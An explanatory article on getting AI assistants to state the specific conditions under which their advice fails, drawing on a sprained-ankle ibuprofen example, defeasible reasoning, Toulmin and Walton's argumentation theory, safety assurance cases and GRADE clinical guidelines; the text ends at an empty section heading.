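# Training AI assistants to state when their own advice fails

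## What it means to state when advice fails

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that companies have trained to answer questions and carry out requests. People often ask them for advice, on anything from choosing a painkiller to fixing a slow database, and such advice rarely holds for everyone. An assistant can give only its recommendation, or it can also say when the recommendation would be wrong. Whether assistants should routinely include these exceptions is an open question, partly because it is easy to list exceptions but hard to list the right ones.

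Suppose a user with a sprained ankle asks what to take for the pain, and the assistant recommends ibuprofen. This is sound advice for most people. *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a page from Britain's National Health Service, lists pain after an injury among the drug's uses and describes it as suitable for most adults. But the recommendation fails if the user takes a blood thinner, has had a stomach ulcer, has kidney disease or is late in pregnancy, all of which appear in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*. The user has mentioned none of these circumstances and may not know they matter.

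A fuller answer would recommend ibuprofen and name the four exceptions. Each exception is a *failure condition*, which is a specific circumstance in which a given piece of advice would be wrong or unsupported. "Specific" means that the user can check whether it applies. For example, people generally know whether they take a blood thinner. Failure conditions also depend on the advice given. If the assistant had recommended paracetamol instead, the pregnancy warning would be largely unnecessary, since the NHS describes paracetamol as usually the best painkiller in pregnancy.

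The words "or unsupported" cover cases where advice has not been shown to be wrong but needs a qualified person's review. For example, the FDA label tells people with an ulcer, kidney disease or a prescription for a blood thinner to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, but does not forbid it. A plain recommendation to take the drug is unsupported for them until someone qualified has looked at their case. Official sources also set different limits for the same condition. The label's strongest pregnancy warning covers the last three months, MedlinePlus' *Ibuprofen*, a US government information page, sets the limit at around 20 weeks, and the NHS advises against the drug throughout pregnancy unless a doctor or pharmacist recommends it. The second and third warnings apply to a woman who is 24 weeks pregnant, but the first does not, so an assistant that writes "late in pregnancy"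 leaves her to guess whether it means her.

### Hedges, disclaimers and other near neighbours

A *hedge* is wording that weakens a claim without saying when it fails, such as "probably" or "it may be". "Ibuprofen will probably help, but it isn't suitable for everyone" is a hedge. It is true, but a user on a blood thinner can't tell from it whether ibuprofen is suitable for them. The NHS page has nearly the same sentence but adds a list of conditions, which is the part a reader can use. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of whether models offer sympathy where the user needed practical advice, uses the same distinction in its scoring guide, where graders are told to look for medical or legal constraints "hedged rather than stated as disqualifying". Graders don't deduct marks for ordinary caveats unless they overwhelm the advice.

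A *disclaimer* is a standard warning that does not depend on the content of the answer, such as "this is not medical advice". Even developers' own rules do not clearly separate disclaimers from failure conditions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) noted that ChatGPT already carries a general disclaimer that is independent of the model's responses. In the same passage, it asked for a further "concise disclaimer" on medical, legal and financial topics, and gave the example "you should seek medical help if…". This could become a failure condition, depending on what follows the "if". In the document's sample answer about dizziness on standing up, the "if" is followed by "sudden, frequent, or severe dizziness", which a user can check. The sample answer about buying a share suggests seeing a financial professional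 but has no "if". OpenAI has since replaced this version with one announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

A refusal ("I can't advise on medication, please ask a pharmacist") withholds the recommendation from everyone, including the majority it would have helped. With a clarifying question ("do you take any other medicines?"), the assistant can check whether an exception applies to the user. If the user answers, the assistant can drop the exception or change the advice, but this takes another exchange. In 2025, OpenAI asked its assistant to weigh that extra exchange against the consequences of a wrong assumption, and suggested that instead of asking a trivial question, it may be better to make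 an assumption the user can correct.

"Assuming you take no blood thinner, try ibuprofen" gives the same information as "Try ibuprofen, but this advice fails if you take a blood thinner." Advice usually rests on assumptions like this one, whether or not the answer states them. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) presents a framework for diagnosing bad product recommendations that separates the needs a user has stated from the assumptions the model has added. *RPCBench* (2026) is a benchmark of recommendation requests with faulty premises or missing information. Under its scoring guide, a model that helps by adding an assumption or distinguishing cases earns full marks only if it states the assumption or limitation and then offers something reasonable on that basis. A model that only points out a gap scores zero, and one that only hedges presumably would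 too.

### Defeaters and scope limits

Every failure condition states a possible *defeater*, the philosophical term for a fact that removes the justification for a conclusion. The vocabulary comes from law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that a contract can have an offer, an acceptance and consideration (something of value given in exchange) and still be void because of fraud or incapacity.

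Most everyday reasoning has this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when the argument is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid", so the premises can be true and the conclusion false. The ankle is sprained, ibuprofen relieves that sort of pain, and most adults can take it. These premises are still true after we learn that the person takes a blood thinner, but the conclusion that they should take ibuprofen no longer holds.

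Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the opposite conclusion is true. If someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, a black swan rebuts that conclusion. In the ankle case, the blood thinner is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason for the user not to take ibuprofen.

An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to think the evidence does not support the conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory visitor who sees red widgets on an assembly line and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor no longer has a reason to think so. In the ankle example, suppose the assistant recommended ibuprofen partly because the user reported having taken it for years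 without trouble, and the user then discovers that the old packets were paracetamol. This doesn't show that ibuprofen is dangerous, but it removes the evidence that it was safe. A rebutting defeater gives the user a reason to look for another remedy, while an undercutting one gives them a reason to look for better evidence, which may show that ibuprofen is fine.

A *scope limit* states which people, places, times or cases the advice covers. The NHS page begins by limiting its information to adults aged 18 or over, so it doesn't support telling a 15-year-old with a sprained ankle to take ibuprofen. It gives no reason against doing so either, and according to MedlinePlus, children older than 12 may usually take non-prescription ibuprofen. A case that falls outside a scope limit therefore normally undercuts the advice but does not rebut it.

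The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates defeaters that are facts outside a person's view from defeaters that are part of the person's own beliefs or experience, which helps explain why anyone would want an adviser to state conditions. The blood thinner is outside the assistant's view, so the assistant can reason faultlessly from what the user typed and still give wrong advice. The user knows about the pills but not about the interaction. A stated condition tells the user about the interaction, and only the user can connect it to the pills.

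### How developers train assistants

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. That much text will normally include medicine labels and clinical guidance, so the model probably already contains the material for the four exceptions.

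A pretrained model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on preferences. In *preference training*, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers while another model is being trained. In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. In mathematics or programming, a program that checks the result can supply the score instead.

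For the ankle question, much depends on who or what scores the answer. A healthy rater may well prefer a short recommendation without exceptions to one with four, though a pharmacist might not. A score that only checks whether "ibuprofen" matches an answer key gives no credit for the exceptions. A model trained on such scores can end up listing the exceptions only when someone asks for them.

### Why a confidence figure cannot replace a condition

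An assistant might be able to give an honest probability that its advice is right instead of stating the exceptions. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers turn out right. For example, if an assistant is calibrated at 90%, about 90 in every 100 answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Developers can reward calibration directly with scoring rules that penalise misplaced confidence.

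Some invented numbers show what a calibrated figure leaves out. Suppose the ibuprofen advice is right in 98% of ordinary cases and in 20% of exceptional ones, and one case in ten is exceptional. The overall rate is then

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.882 + 0.020 = 0.902.

An assistant that cannot tell the groups apart and gives "90%" to everyone is almost perfectly calibrated. For 1,000 users the result looks like this:

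| Group | Users | Advice right | Advice wrong | Confidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 882 | 18 | 90% |
| Exceptional | 100 | 20 | 80 | 90% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 902 | 98 | 90% |

The figure is too low for the ordinary users and far too high for the others, who receive 80 of the 98 errors. Users also can't protect themselves by setting a threshold. Someone who acts on anything above 85% will act whichever group they are in, and someone who requires 95% won't act in either.

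People can draw an inference from the number that Pollock calls the statistical syllogism: this is an A, an A is very probably a B, so (defeasibly) this is a B. For example, ibuprofen is right for most people with a sprained ankle, so it is right for me. That is reasonable for a person who knows nothing further, but a user who knows they take a blood thinner belongs to a class where the rate is 20%.

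Now suppose the assistant states the conditions, and every exceptional user recognises the description and holds off. Nine hundred people follow the advice and it goes wrong for 18 of them, down from 98. However, 20 of the exceptional users would have been fine with ibuprofen, and they now go without it or spend time asking a pharmacist.

A better-informed assistant would give better numbers. With the user's medical record, it could give one person 98% and another 20%, and be calibrated both times. It could also give everyone both figures, "98% unless you take a blood thinner, in which case 20%", but that is still stating a failure condition, with numbers added. The argument for stating conditions applies only when the user knows a fact that the assistant doesn't. If the assistant already knows the fact, it should just change the advice.

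By the same arithmetic, a condition is worthless if it has no bearing on whether the advice is right. Suppose the assistant warns left-handed users not to follow its ibuprofen advice, though handedness makes no difference. The advice is right for about 90% of left-handed and right-handed users alike, so the warning turns away about nine people who would have been fine for each one it protects. The genuine conditions turned away one such person for every four they protected.

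### The questions the practice raises

The first problem is choosing which conditions to state, since nobody can state them all. Early AI researchers called this the *qualification problem*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that a planning program has to presume an action will succeed once a short list of prerequisites is met. Scientific laws with exceptions raise a related problem, according to the same article, because a full list of exceptions would be unmanageable and would include some that nobody has yet encountered or could imagine. The four conditions in the ankle example are already a selection. The NHS list of people whom ibuprofen may not suit also includes people with asthma or chickenpox, and the page still refers readers to the leaflet in the packet.

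The assistant then has to identify the conditions under which its advice fails. It can recall those for ibuprofen from the drug's label, where a regulator has written them down. Advice about a lease or a career change has no such label, so the assistant has to work out the exceptions itself, perhaps with the help of the standard "critical questions" that argumentation theorists use to test an argument.

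A condition that sounds right may also be spurious. A known example in philosophy is the case of Tom Grabit, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A witness sees Tom steal a library book, but Tom's mother says he was abroad and his identical twin was in the library. Her testimony looks like a defeater until we learn that she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. A model can fluently generate similarly spurious warnings, and readers have no easy way to tell them from real ones.

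Finally, the assistant's warnings help only if users act on them. The calculation above assumed that all 100 exceptional users did. If only half of them hold off, the number who follow wrong advice falls to 58 instead of 18. If the warnings also deter one ordinary user in ten, about 88 people miss advice that was right for them. Few studies test selection, discovery, truth and use together, so most of the evidence addresses only one of these questions.

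## What argumentation theory asks of an adviser

Nobody can state every exception to a piece of advice, so it matters whether an adviser is obliged to state any, and who has to raise them. Researchers in argumentation theory, the study of how people support and criticise claims in ordinary discussion, have worked on versions of this problem since the 1950s. The theory covers what a good argument should contain, but provides no evidence on whether people do better with an assistant that follows it.

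### Toulmin's "unless" clause

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts. *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a reference page from the French research laboratory ICAR, retells his standard example as a conversation. A speaker claims that Harry is a British subject. When a challenger asks what she bases this on, she answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger asks why that supports her claim, and she gives a general rule, the *warrant*, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Asked to support the rule, she cites the statutes behind it. When the challenger says that Harry might be an exception, she qualifies her claim, saying that Harry is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has become an American citizen.

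The ibuprofen advice fits the same frame:

| Part | What it does | In the ankle example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | You should take ibuprofen |
| Grounds (Toulmin's "data") | Give the facts of the case | You have sprained your ankle and it hurts |
| Warrant | Links the grounds to the claim | Adults with pain from an injury can generally take ibuprofen |
| Backing | Gives the warrant its authority | The drug's label and the NHS guidance |
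| Qualifier | Shows how strongly the grounds support the claim | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Names the circumstances that set the warrant aside | Unless you take a blood thinner, have had a stomach ulcer, have kidney disease or are late in pregnancy |

The last row, the rebuttal, lists failure conditions, and the qualifier in the row above it is only a hedge on its own. ICAR treats the two as inseparable, so a qualifier should reflect real rebuttals and not be a "face-saving softener". On that reading, an assistant that writes "ibuprofen will probably help" should be able to explain why it only said "probably". Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, a short summary from Britain's defence research laboratory, defines the qualifier more loosely, as the degree of force that the data give the claim. A calibrated "90%" would satisfy Dstl's definition but not ICAR's.

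ICAR notes that an argument has no qualifier or rebuttal when its warrant is a calculation based on stable scientific laws. An assistant that converts 400 milligrams to grams therefore has no exceptions to state.

Toulmin's "rebuttal" is different from Pollock's "rebutting defeater", despite the similar names. The factory visitor and the red lamps are a version of Pollock's own example of undercutting, which Walton describes in *On a Razor's Edge* (2014). Gordon, Prakken and Walton point out in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007) that Toulmin's rebuttals also work by undercutting, so Pollock would class them as undercutters. Real exceptions often both undercut and rebut. For example, being on a blood thinner sets aside the rule that adults can generally take ibuprofen, and it is also a reason not to take ibuprofen.

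### Schemes and their critical questions

Toulmin's model has a slot for exceptions but no guidance on which ones to look for. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton tried to supply that guidance by cataloguing common patterns of everyday argument, which he called *argumentation schemes*, and attaching to each a set of *critical questions* about how that pattern typically goes wrong. *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) discusses two schemes that bear directly on advice.

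The scheme for expert opinion describes the reasoning of a user who follows the assistant because it seems to know about medicines. In this scheme, source E is an expert in a subject that contains proposition A, E asserts A, and so A is true. The six critical questions are how credible E is as an expert, whether E's expertise is in the right field, what E actually said that implies A, whether E is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether E's assertion rests on evidence. Most of these apply to software, though imperfectly. The question about fields matters because skill at programming, for instance, is little evidence of an assistant's grasp of drug interactions. The question about agreement matters in the ankle example because the official sources set different limits for ibuprofen in pregnancy. But all six questions concern the adviser or the support for its opinion,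 so a user could get reassuring answers to all of them and still not learn that blood thinners matter.

The scheme for practical reasoning describes the advice itself. A person has a goal, considers the available means, selects one, knows of nothing that prevents it and finds the side effects acceptable, and so ought to do it. Its questions come much closer to the exceptions:

| Critical question | What it could bring up about ibuprofen |
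|---|---|
| Are there alternative means of reaching the goal? | Paracetamol also relieves pain |
| Is this means acceptable, or the best one? | For someone who is pregnant, paracetamol is usually better |
| Is it possible for this person to do it? | The user may be unable to swallow tablets |
| Are there negative side effects to consider? | The drug may harm someone with a stomach ulcer |
| Does the person have other goals that conflict with this one? | The user also wants a blood thinner to go on working safely |

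The right-hand column had to come from somewhere else. The question about side effects is useful, but only someone who already knows about ulcers can answer it. Godden and Walton quote the philosopher J. Anthony Blair, who says that critical questions come from knowledge of the circumstances in which normally good reasoning has exceptions. The lists of questions also grew out of teaching and the study of examples, without an overall plan, and *The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (Wagemans, 2011) calls Walton's suggestions for expert opinion useful but "fairly unsystematic". The lists make a reasonable checklist for a person or a model that has the relevant knowledge, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can write such questions themselves.

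### Who has to raise an exception

If the user asks none of these questions, whether the advice still stands depends on who bears the burden of proof. Gordon and colleagues describe two rival theories. In the first, asking a critical question defeats an argument until the speaker answers it, while in the second, the questioner must first produce some evidence. "What is that based on?" seems to fit the first theory, because an adviser who can't answer is less credible. "Perhaps you're unreliable" fits the second, because anyone can say it about anybody.

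Walton recalls running into the difficulty in 2001, when the computer scientist Chris Reed asked him whether an argument diagram could represent critical questions as statements. Walton replied that he couldn't see how, since some questions defeat an argument just by being asked and others do nothing without evidence. The eventual solution was to decide the burden question by question. It became a founding feature of Carneades, a formal model and computer program for evaluating arguments, which sorts the premises of an argument into three types:

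| Type of premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise ("your pain comes from an injury") | Holds only if the arguments so far support it | Holds only if the arguments so far support it |
| Assumption ("this advice rests on evidence") | Holds without support | Holds only if the arguments so far support it |
| Exception ("you take a blood thinner") | Blocks the advice only if the arguments so far support it | Blocks the advice only if the arguments so far support it |

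The speaker has to defend assumptions when asked, while the other party has to raise exceptions and support them. The *proof standard* sets how much support is enough. The weakest standard, a "scintilla of evidence", requires one argument in favour whose premises hold. A stricter one requires an argument in favour that outranks every sound opposing argument.

Gordon and colleagues stress that the choice of type is a matter of policy, and as a general principle they put the burden on whoever has better access to the evidence. In the scheme for expert opinion, they treat unreliability and disagreement among experts as exceptions, because it is easier to produce one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there are none. For an AI assistant, the same principle might well reverse the choice about disagreement, because an assistant that has learned both the British and American guidance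 is better placed than the user to notice that they differ.

*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) uses a murder trial under Californian law as its main example. The prosecution has to prove a killing and malice. Self-defence is an exception, so the defence has to raise it, and does so with a witness who says that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. Lawyers call this the burden of production. The prosecution then has the burden of persuasion, which means it must persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence. This split suggests a sensible rule for advice. A user who asks "I take something for my heart, does that matter?" has met the burden of production, and the assistant should then have to show that the pill makes no difference. The paper's formal model shows that when the evidence is evenly balanced, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of persuasion.

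### When the user does not know what to ask

The division between assumptions and exceptions works less well for a user who takes a blood thinner but doesn't know that it matters and so doesn't mention it. In Carneades, the statement that the user takes a blood thinner then fails even the scintilla standard, because nobody has argued for it, and the exception doesn't block the argument for ibuprofen. If the other premises hold and there is no counterargument, "take ibuprofen" is acceptable. This result is intended, since Gordon and colleagues define acceptability relative to the arguments that people have exchanged and distinguish it from truth. But it means that the advice can be acceptable because the user didn't know to mention the blood thinner.

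Turning the exception into an assumption ("you take no blood thinner") does not help, because an assumption also holds until someone questions it. The two types differ only once somebody has raised the subject. Making it an ordinary premise would protect the user, since the assistant would have to establish the fact before recommending anything. In practice, though, an assistant with a dozen exceptions to rule out would have to ask a dozen questions before advising someone with a sprained ankle.

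An assistant can avoid this problem by stating the condition. If it raises the exception by saying "This advice fails if you take a blood thinner" and the user replies "I do", the user has supplied all the evidence needed to establish the exception, and the original argument no longer supports ibuprofen. The principle of better access also implies that the assistant should raise the exception, because it has the information about the interaction, and that the user should check it, because they know which pills they take.

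Gordon and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They built Carneades for persuasion dialogues, in which parties dispute a claim, and left deliberation, in which people work together on a problem, to future research. The difference matters here because a defendant in a murder trial has every reason to look for exceptions and usually has a lawyer who knows what they are, while someone asking about a sore ankle has neither that incentive nor that help.

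Courts have faced the same problem with doctors. In the leading British case, the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. The child suffered a brain injury. The obstetrician testified that she would have explained the risk if the patient had asked about it specifically. In an earlier case, *Sidaway*, the court had given weight to whether the patient asked, an approach the *Montgomery* judges called "profoundly unsatisfactory". Patients who know least about the risks most need the information but are least able to ask for it. The judges added that it is hard to separate a question from a general expression of worry, and that most patients feel at least somewhat intimidated. The court allowed the mother's appeal (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2015).

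The judgment concerns the legal duties of health professionals and does not bind a chatbot. Part of its reasoning also applies less strongly here, because typing a follow-up question is probably less daunting than interrupting a consultant. Walton warns, though, that laypeople tend to defer to experts and may feel it is inappropriate to question them. The judgment's argument about patients' ignorance applies fully, because a user who has never heard of the interaction can't ask about it.

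The court required doctors to disclose only *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant, or that the doctor knows or should know this particular patient would. The court took this test from an Australian case in which a risk of blindness in one eye mattered more because the patient was already blind in the other. *Update on the UK law on consent*, a commentary in a medical ethics journal, repeats the judges' warning against "bombarding" patients with technical information.

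In Walton's theory, a *proleptic argument* answers an objection before anyone raises it. In his example, the speaker strengthens a claim by showing in advance what evidence the expert had. Stating a failure condition is less comfortable for the speaker, who concedes that the objection is right wherever it applies.

### How safety engineers record defeaters

Some professions already expect the person making a claim to look for its exceptions. Safety engineers write *assurance cases*, which are structured arguments that a system, such as a train, meets its safety requirements. Regulators often require these cases, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025). Engineers call the gaps in their evidence and reasoning *defeaters*, a term borrowed from philosophy.

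An engineer who wants a system approved has an obvious motive to overlook its faults. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming the method, therefore makes a systematic search for defeaters a central demand. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how engineers try to reduce confirmation bias in this search by writing counterclaims, and even whole counter-cases, against their own conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, so its team also ran workshops to find them.

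One branch of this work, *eliminative argumentation*, builds confidence in a claim by removing doubts about it one at a time. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that this method adds a third type of defeater to Pollock's two, the undermining defeater, which is a reason the evidence might be unreliable. "Undercutting" then covers only flaws in the step from premises to conclusion. The user who remembered years of safe ibuprofen use but had really been taking paracetamol is a case of undermining under this scheme, though Pollock's would class it as undercutting. Engineers can end a line of doubt about an inference with the mark "Is OK", but only when the step is true by definition and so cannot be undercut.

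The engineers also write down why they took each doubt seriously or dismissed it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record with fields for the rationale, the underlying assumptions and the severity. It stresses the rationale for dismissals, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably doubts that make an argument look well tested without testing it. One example would be a warning to left-handed users about ibuprofen, which would make a list of exceptions look more thorough even though no one could give a rationale for it.

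Under the strict stopping rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until the team has either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The team should address the most significant defeaters first. Engineers can use this rule to check that they have dealt with every defeater on their list, but not to check that the list is complete. Gohar and Hunter note that the search for defeaters has no agreed structure, and they sorted real examples into seven broad categories to help supply one.

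An assistant could work in much the same way. If the user has said that he is a 60-year-old man with healthy kidneys, the assistant can drop the warnings about pregnancy and kidney problems. Any doubt it can't settle from the conversation is a residual doubt, and it can consider mentioning the serious ones in its answer. The answer need not include the full record. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) similarly proposes that an AI agent should record its claims, warrants, tests and missing evidence before it stores a memory or commits to a plan. The paper presents a design and leaves the evaluation to future work.

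### Where the questioning can stop

Godden and Walton call the problem of when to stop asking critical questions the *completeness problem*. Each question covers one typical way for an argument to fail, so a bad answer to any of them defeats the argument, but good answers to all of them do not guarantee the conclusion, because new information can always turn up. They argue that an evaluation is complete only relative to a particular body of information, and that questioning on a point ends when one side can't meet its burden of proof. They also hold that a conclusion can be acceptable even if nobody has asked every question. The speaker must be able to answer the questions if they are asked, but doesn't have to answer them all beforehand.

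This standard can be easy to meet. In one of Godden and Walton's examples, someone asks a speaker whether there are other ways to reach the goal. The speaker replies that those are all the options they can think of, and asks whether the questioner can think of any others. Godden and Walton consider this an adequate reply, and the questioner now has to come up with an alternative. This seems fair between equals, but when an assistant replies this way to a layperson, it leaves the search to the person less able to do it.

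*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a working tool that makes conclusions open to challenge in a stronger sense. It displays rules that allow exceptions, in the form "if this, then normally that", and users can open any conclusion to see the challenges to it and the replies. They can also suspend an assumption and see which conclusions would change before committing to it. The largest built-in example, a lawsuit over the ownership of a baseball, has 20 assumptions and 38 rules, and the program builds 77 arguments and 24 attacks from them. A language model translates between plain English and the formal rules, but a conventional program works out what follows from the rules. That program can find only the exceptions that follow from what people have entered. If nobody had written a rule about blood thinners, a user could suspend every assumption in an ankle scenario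 without discovering the interaction.

In general, then, the theory requires little more of an adviser than openness to challenge, which is much less than listing every exception. The argument for mentioning blood thinners unprompted also depends on the assistant knowing that they matter when the user may not. If both know, or if the exception wouldn't change what the user should do, the theory gives the assistant no reason to mention it.

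## How clinical guidelines state their exceptions

Argumentation theory helps settle who should raise an exception but is little help in writing one. Medicine has more practice at this. Doctors who use a clinical guideline can't question the experts who wrote it, so the experts have to include the exceptions in the text. Researchers have also counted and checked these exceptions, which they have rarely done for other kinds of advice, but their studies concern doctors and patients, not AI assistants.

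### How a panel builds a recommendation

A guideline panel begins with a question that names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO for short). For the sprained ankle, a panel might ask whether adults with a recent sprain (population) have less pain after three days (outcome) if they take ibuprofen (intervention) instead of paracetamol (comparison). The population is a scope limit, and the panel sets it before looking at any results.

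*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *indirectness* for a mismatch between the available studies and the question. For example, a panel writing about pancreatitis in children found very little evidence on antibiotics for that age group, so it relied on studies of adults and described the evidence as limited. A mismatch can also develop later, as it did for some covid-19 antibody treatments when the omicron variant spread. But many differences between patients matter less than one might expect because, according to Guyatt and colleagues, a treatment's relative effect, such as halving a risk, seldom differs in people who have other illnesses or a higher initial risk.

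The panel then rates the evidence, often using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain defines high certainty as strong confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low certainty as meaning that the true effect probably differs markedly from it. Panels lower the rating for flawed studies, conflicting results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs that some results went unpublished. A certainty rating, like the calibrated "90%" in the ibuprofen example, applies to the whole group and doesn't show whether a particular patient is an exception.

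The panel also decides how strongly to recommend the treatment. Under the rules in Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues' *Core GRADE 7* (2025), a recommendation is *strong* when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and *conditional* (or "weak") when the balance is less clear. Strong recommendations generally require high or moderate certainty. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* gives the usual interpretation of the two grades:

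| Reader | Strong ("we recommend") | Conditional ("we suggest") |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | All or almost all informed people would follow the advice | Most informed people would follow it, but a substantial number would not |
| Clinicians | Most patients should receive the treatment | Different choices may suit different patients, so the clinician should take time to find out what each one values |

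A conditional recommendation need not state a condition. *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults* used the label both when the balance of benefits and harms could vary substantially between clinical situations and when it was close. "We suggest ibuprofen" could therefore mean that ibuprofen is clearly right for most people and clearly wrong for some, or that it is slightly better than paracetamol for everyone. The panel could name the exceptions in the first case, but in the second there are none, and patients can reasonably go by their own preferences. On its own, "we suggest" is a hedge, because readers can't tell which meaning applies.

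GRADE has further rules that partly make up for this. Panels should identify any subgroups that may need a different recommendation. Guyatt and colleagues also require panels to state the values and preferences behind each recommendation. If a panel writes that it gave more weight to preventing strokes than to avoiding bleeds, a patient with the opposite priorities can tell that the recommendation may not suit them. These rules still leave a lot to judgement. *When probiotics guidelines differ* points out that groups applying GRADE to the same evidence can reach different conclusions.

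### A recommendation and its contraindications

A *contraindication* is a reason a patient should not have a particular treatment, and is the closest thing in medicine to a failure condition. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) describes a 72-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who also has heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and chronic kidney disease, and takes the blood thinner warfarin. Guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommend several drugs for his blood sugar, but most of them come with exceptions that apply to him. The exceptions for kidney disease depend on the eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, and his is 37.

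| Drug | Circumstance | What the doctor should do | Does it apply to him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | eGFR below 45 | Review the dose | Yes |
| Metformin | eGFR below 30 | Avoid the drug | No |
| A sulphonylurea | Patient takes warfarin | Monitor blood clotting closely, or change the blood thinner | Yes |
| Pioglitazone | Heart failure | Do not use the drug | Yes |

Guidelines for metformin pair a fact the doctor can check with an action to take. If the patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 45, the doctor should review the usual dose. If it is below 30, the patient should not take metformin at all. An assistant that wrote "be careful with metformin if you have kidney problems" would leave out that difference.

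In a second example from Dumbreck and colleagues, a 63-year-old woman has become depressed after a heart attack. She takes aspirin and clopidogrel, which both raise the risk of bleeding, and the antidepressants that NICE recommends first would raise it further. She tells her doctor that she also buys ibuprofen over the counter for her knees, which adds to the risk. The doctor prescribes a different antidepressant and advises her not to take ibuprofen. A doctor who relied on her list of prescriptions would have missed the ibuprofen.

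### Working out where the advice reverses

Some contraindications come from comparing benefits with harms. Suppose a drug prevents 40 heart attacks and causes 15 bleeds for every 1,000 average patients who take it, and each bleed is as bad as a heart attack. The drug does more good than harm, so the panel recommends it.

Now suppose that the drug raises everyone's bleeding risk by the same proportion. Patients who start with twice the average risk will have 30 extra bleeds per 1,000, which is still fewer than 40. The benefit and the harm are equal when

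15 × (patient's bleeding risk ÷ average bleeding risk) = 40,

which gives a ratio of 40 ÷ 15, or about 2.7. The advice reverses for patients whose bleeding risk is more than about 2.7 times the average, because the drug then causes more than 40 bleeds per 1,000.

That limit moves if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Bleeds caused per 1,000 at which the advice reverses | Multiple of the average bleeding risk |
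|---|---|---|
| A bleed is as bad as a heart attack | 40 | 2.7 |
| A bleed is twice as bad | 20 | 1.3 |
| A bleed is half as bad | 80 | 5.3 |
| Equally bad, but the patient has half the average risk of a heart attack | 20 | 1.3 |

The second and third rows show why panels have to state their values, because two patients with identical test results could correctly make opposite choices. In practice, the outcomes a treatment prevents and those it causes are rarely equally bad. In *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments*, Suzumura, Jahn and colleagues (2026) explain a GRADE method that adjusts for this by setting lower thresholds for worse outcomes. In their example, preventing 70 leg-vein clots per 1,000 people counts as a small benefit, but causing 70 brain bleeds per 1,000 counts as a moderate harm. They caution that the method's standard coefficients come from hypothetical scenarios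 and that weighing all the outcomes together remains difficult.

"More than 2.7 times the average bleeding risk" is also a poor failure condition, because hardly anyone knows their own multiple. The panel has to turn it into facts that people do know, such as a previous stomach bleed or a second blood-thinning drug. To do that, it needs to know how much each fact raises the risk, and often it doesn't. Dumbreck and colleagues note that the harms of many interactions are poorly quantified, partly because trials usually enrol younger, healthier people than the patients doctors see.

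### Threshold analysis

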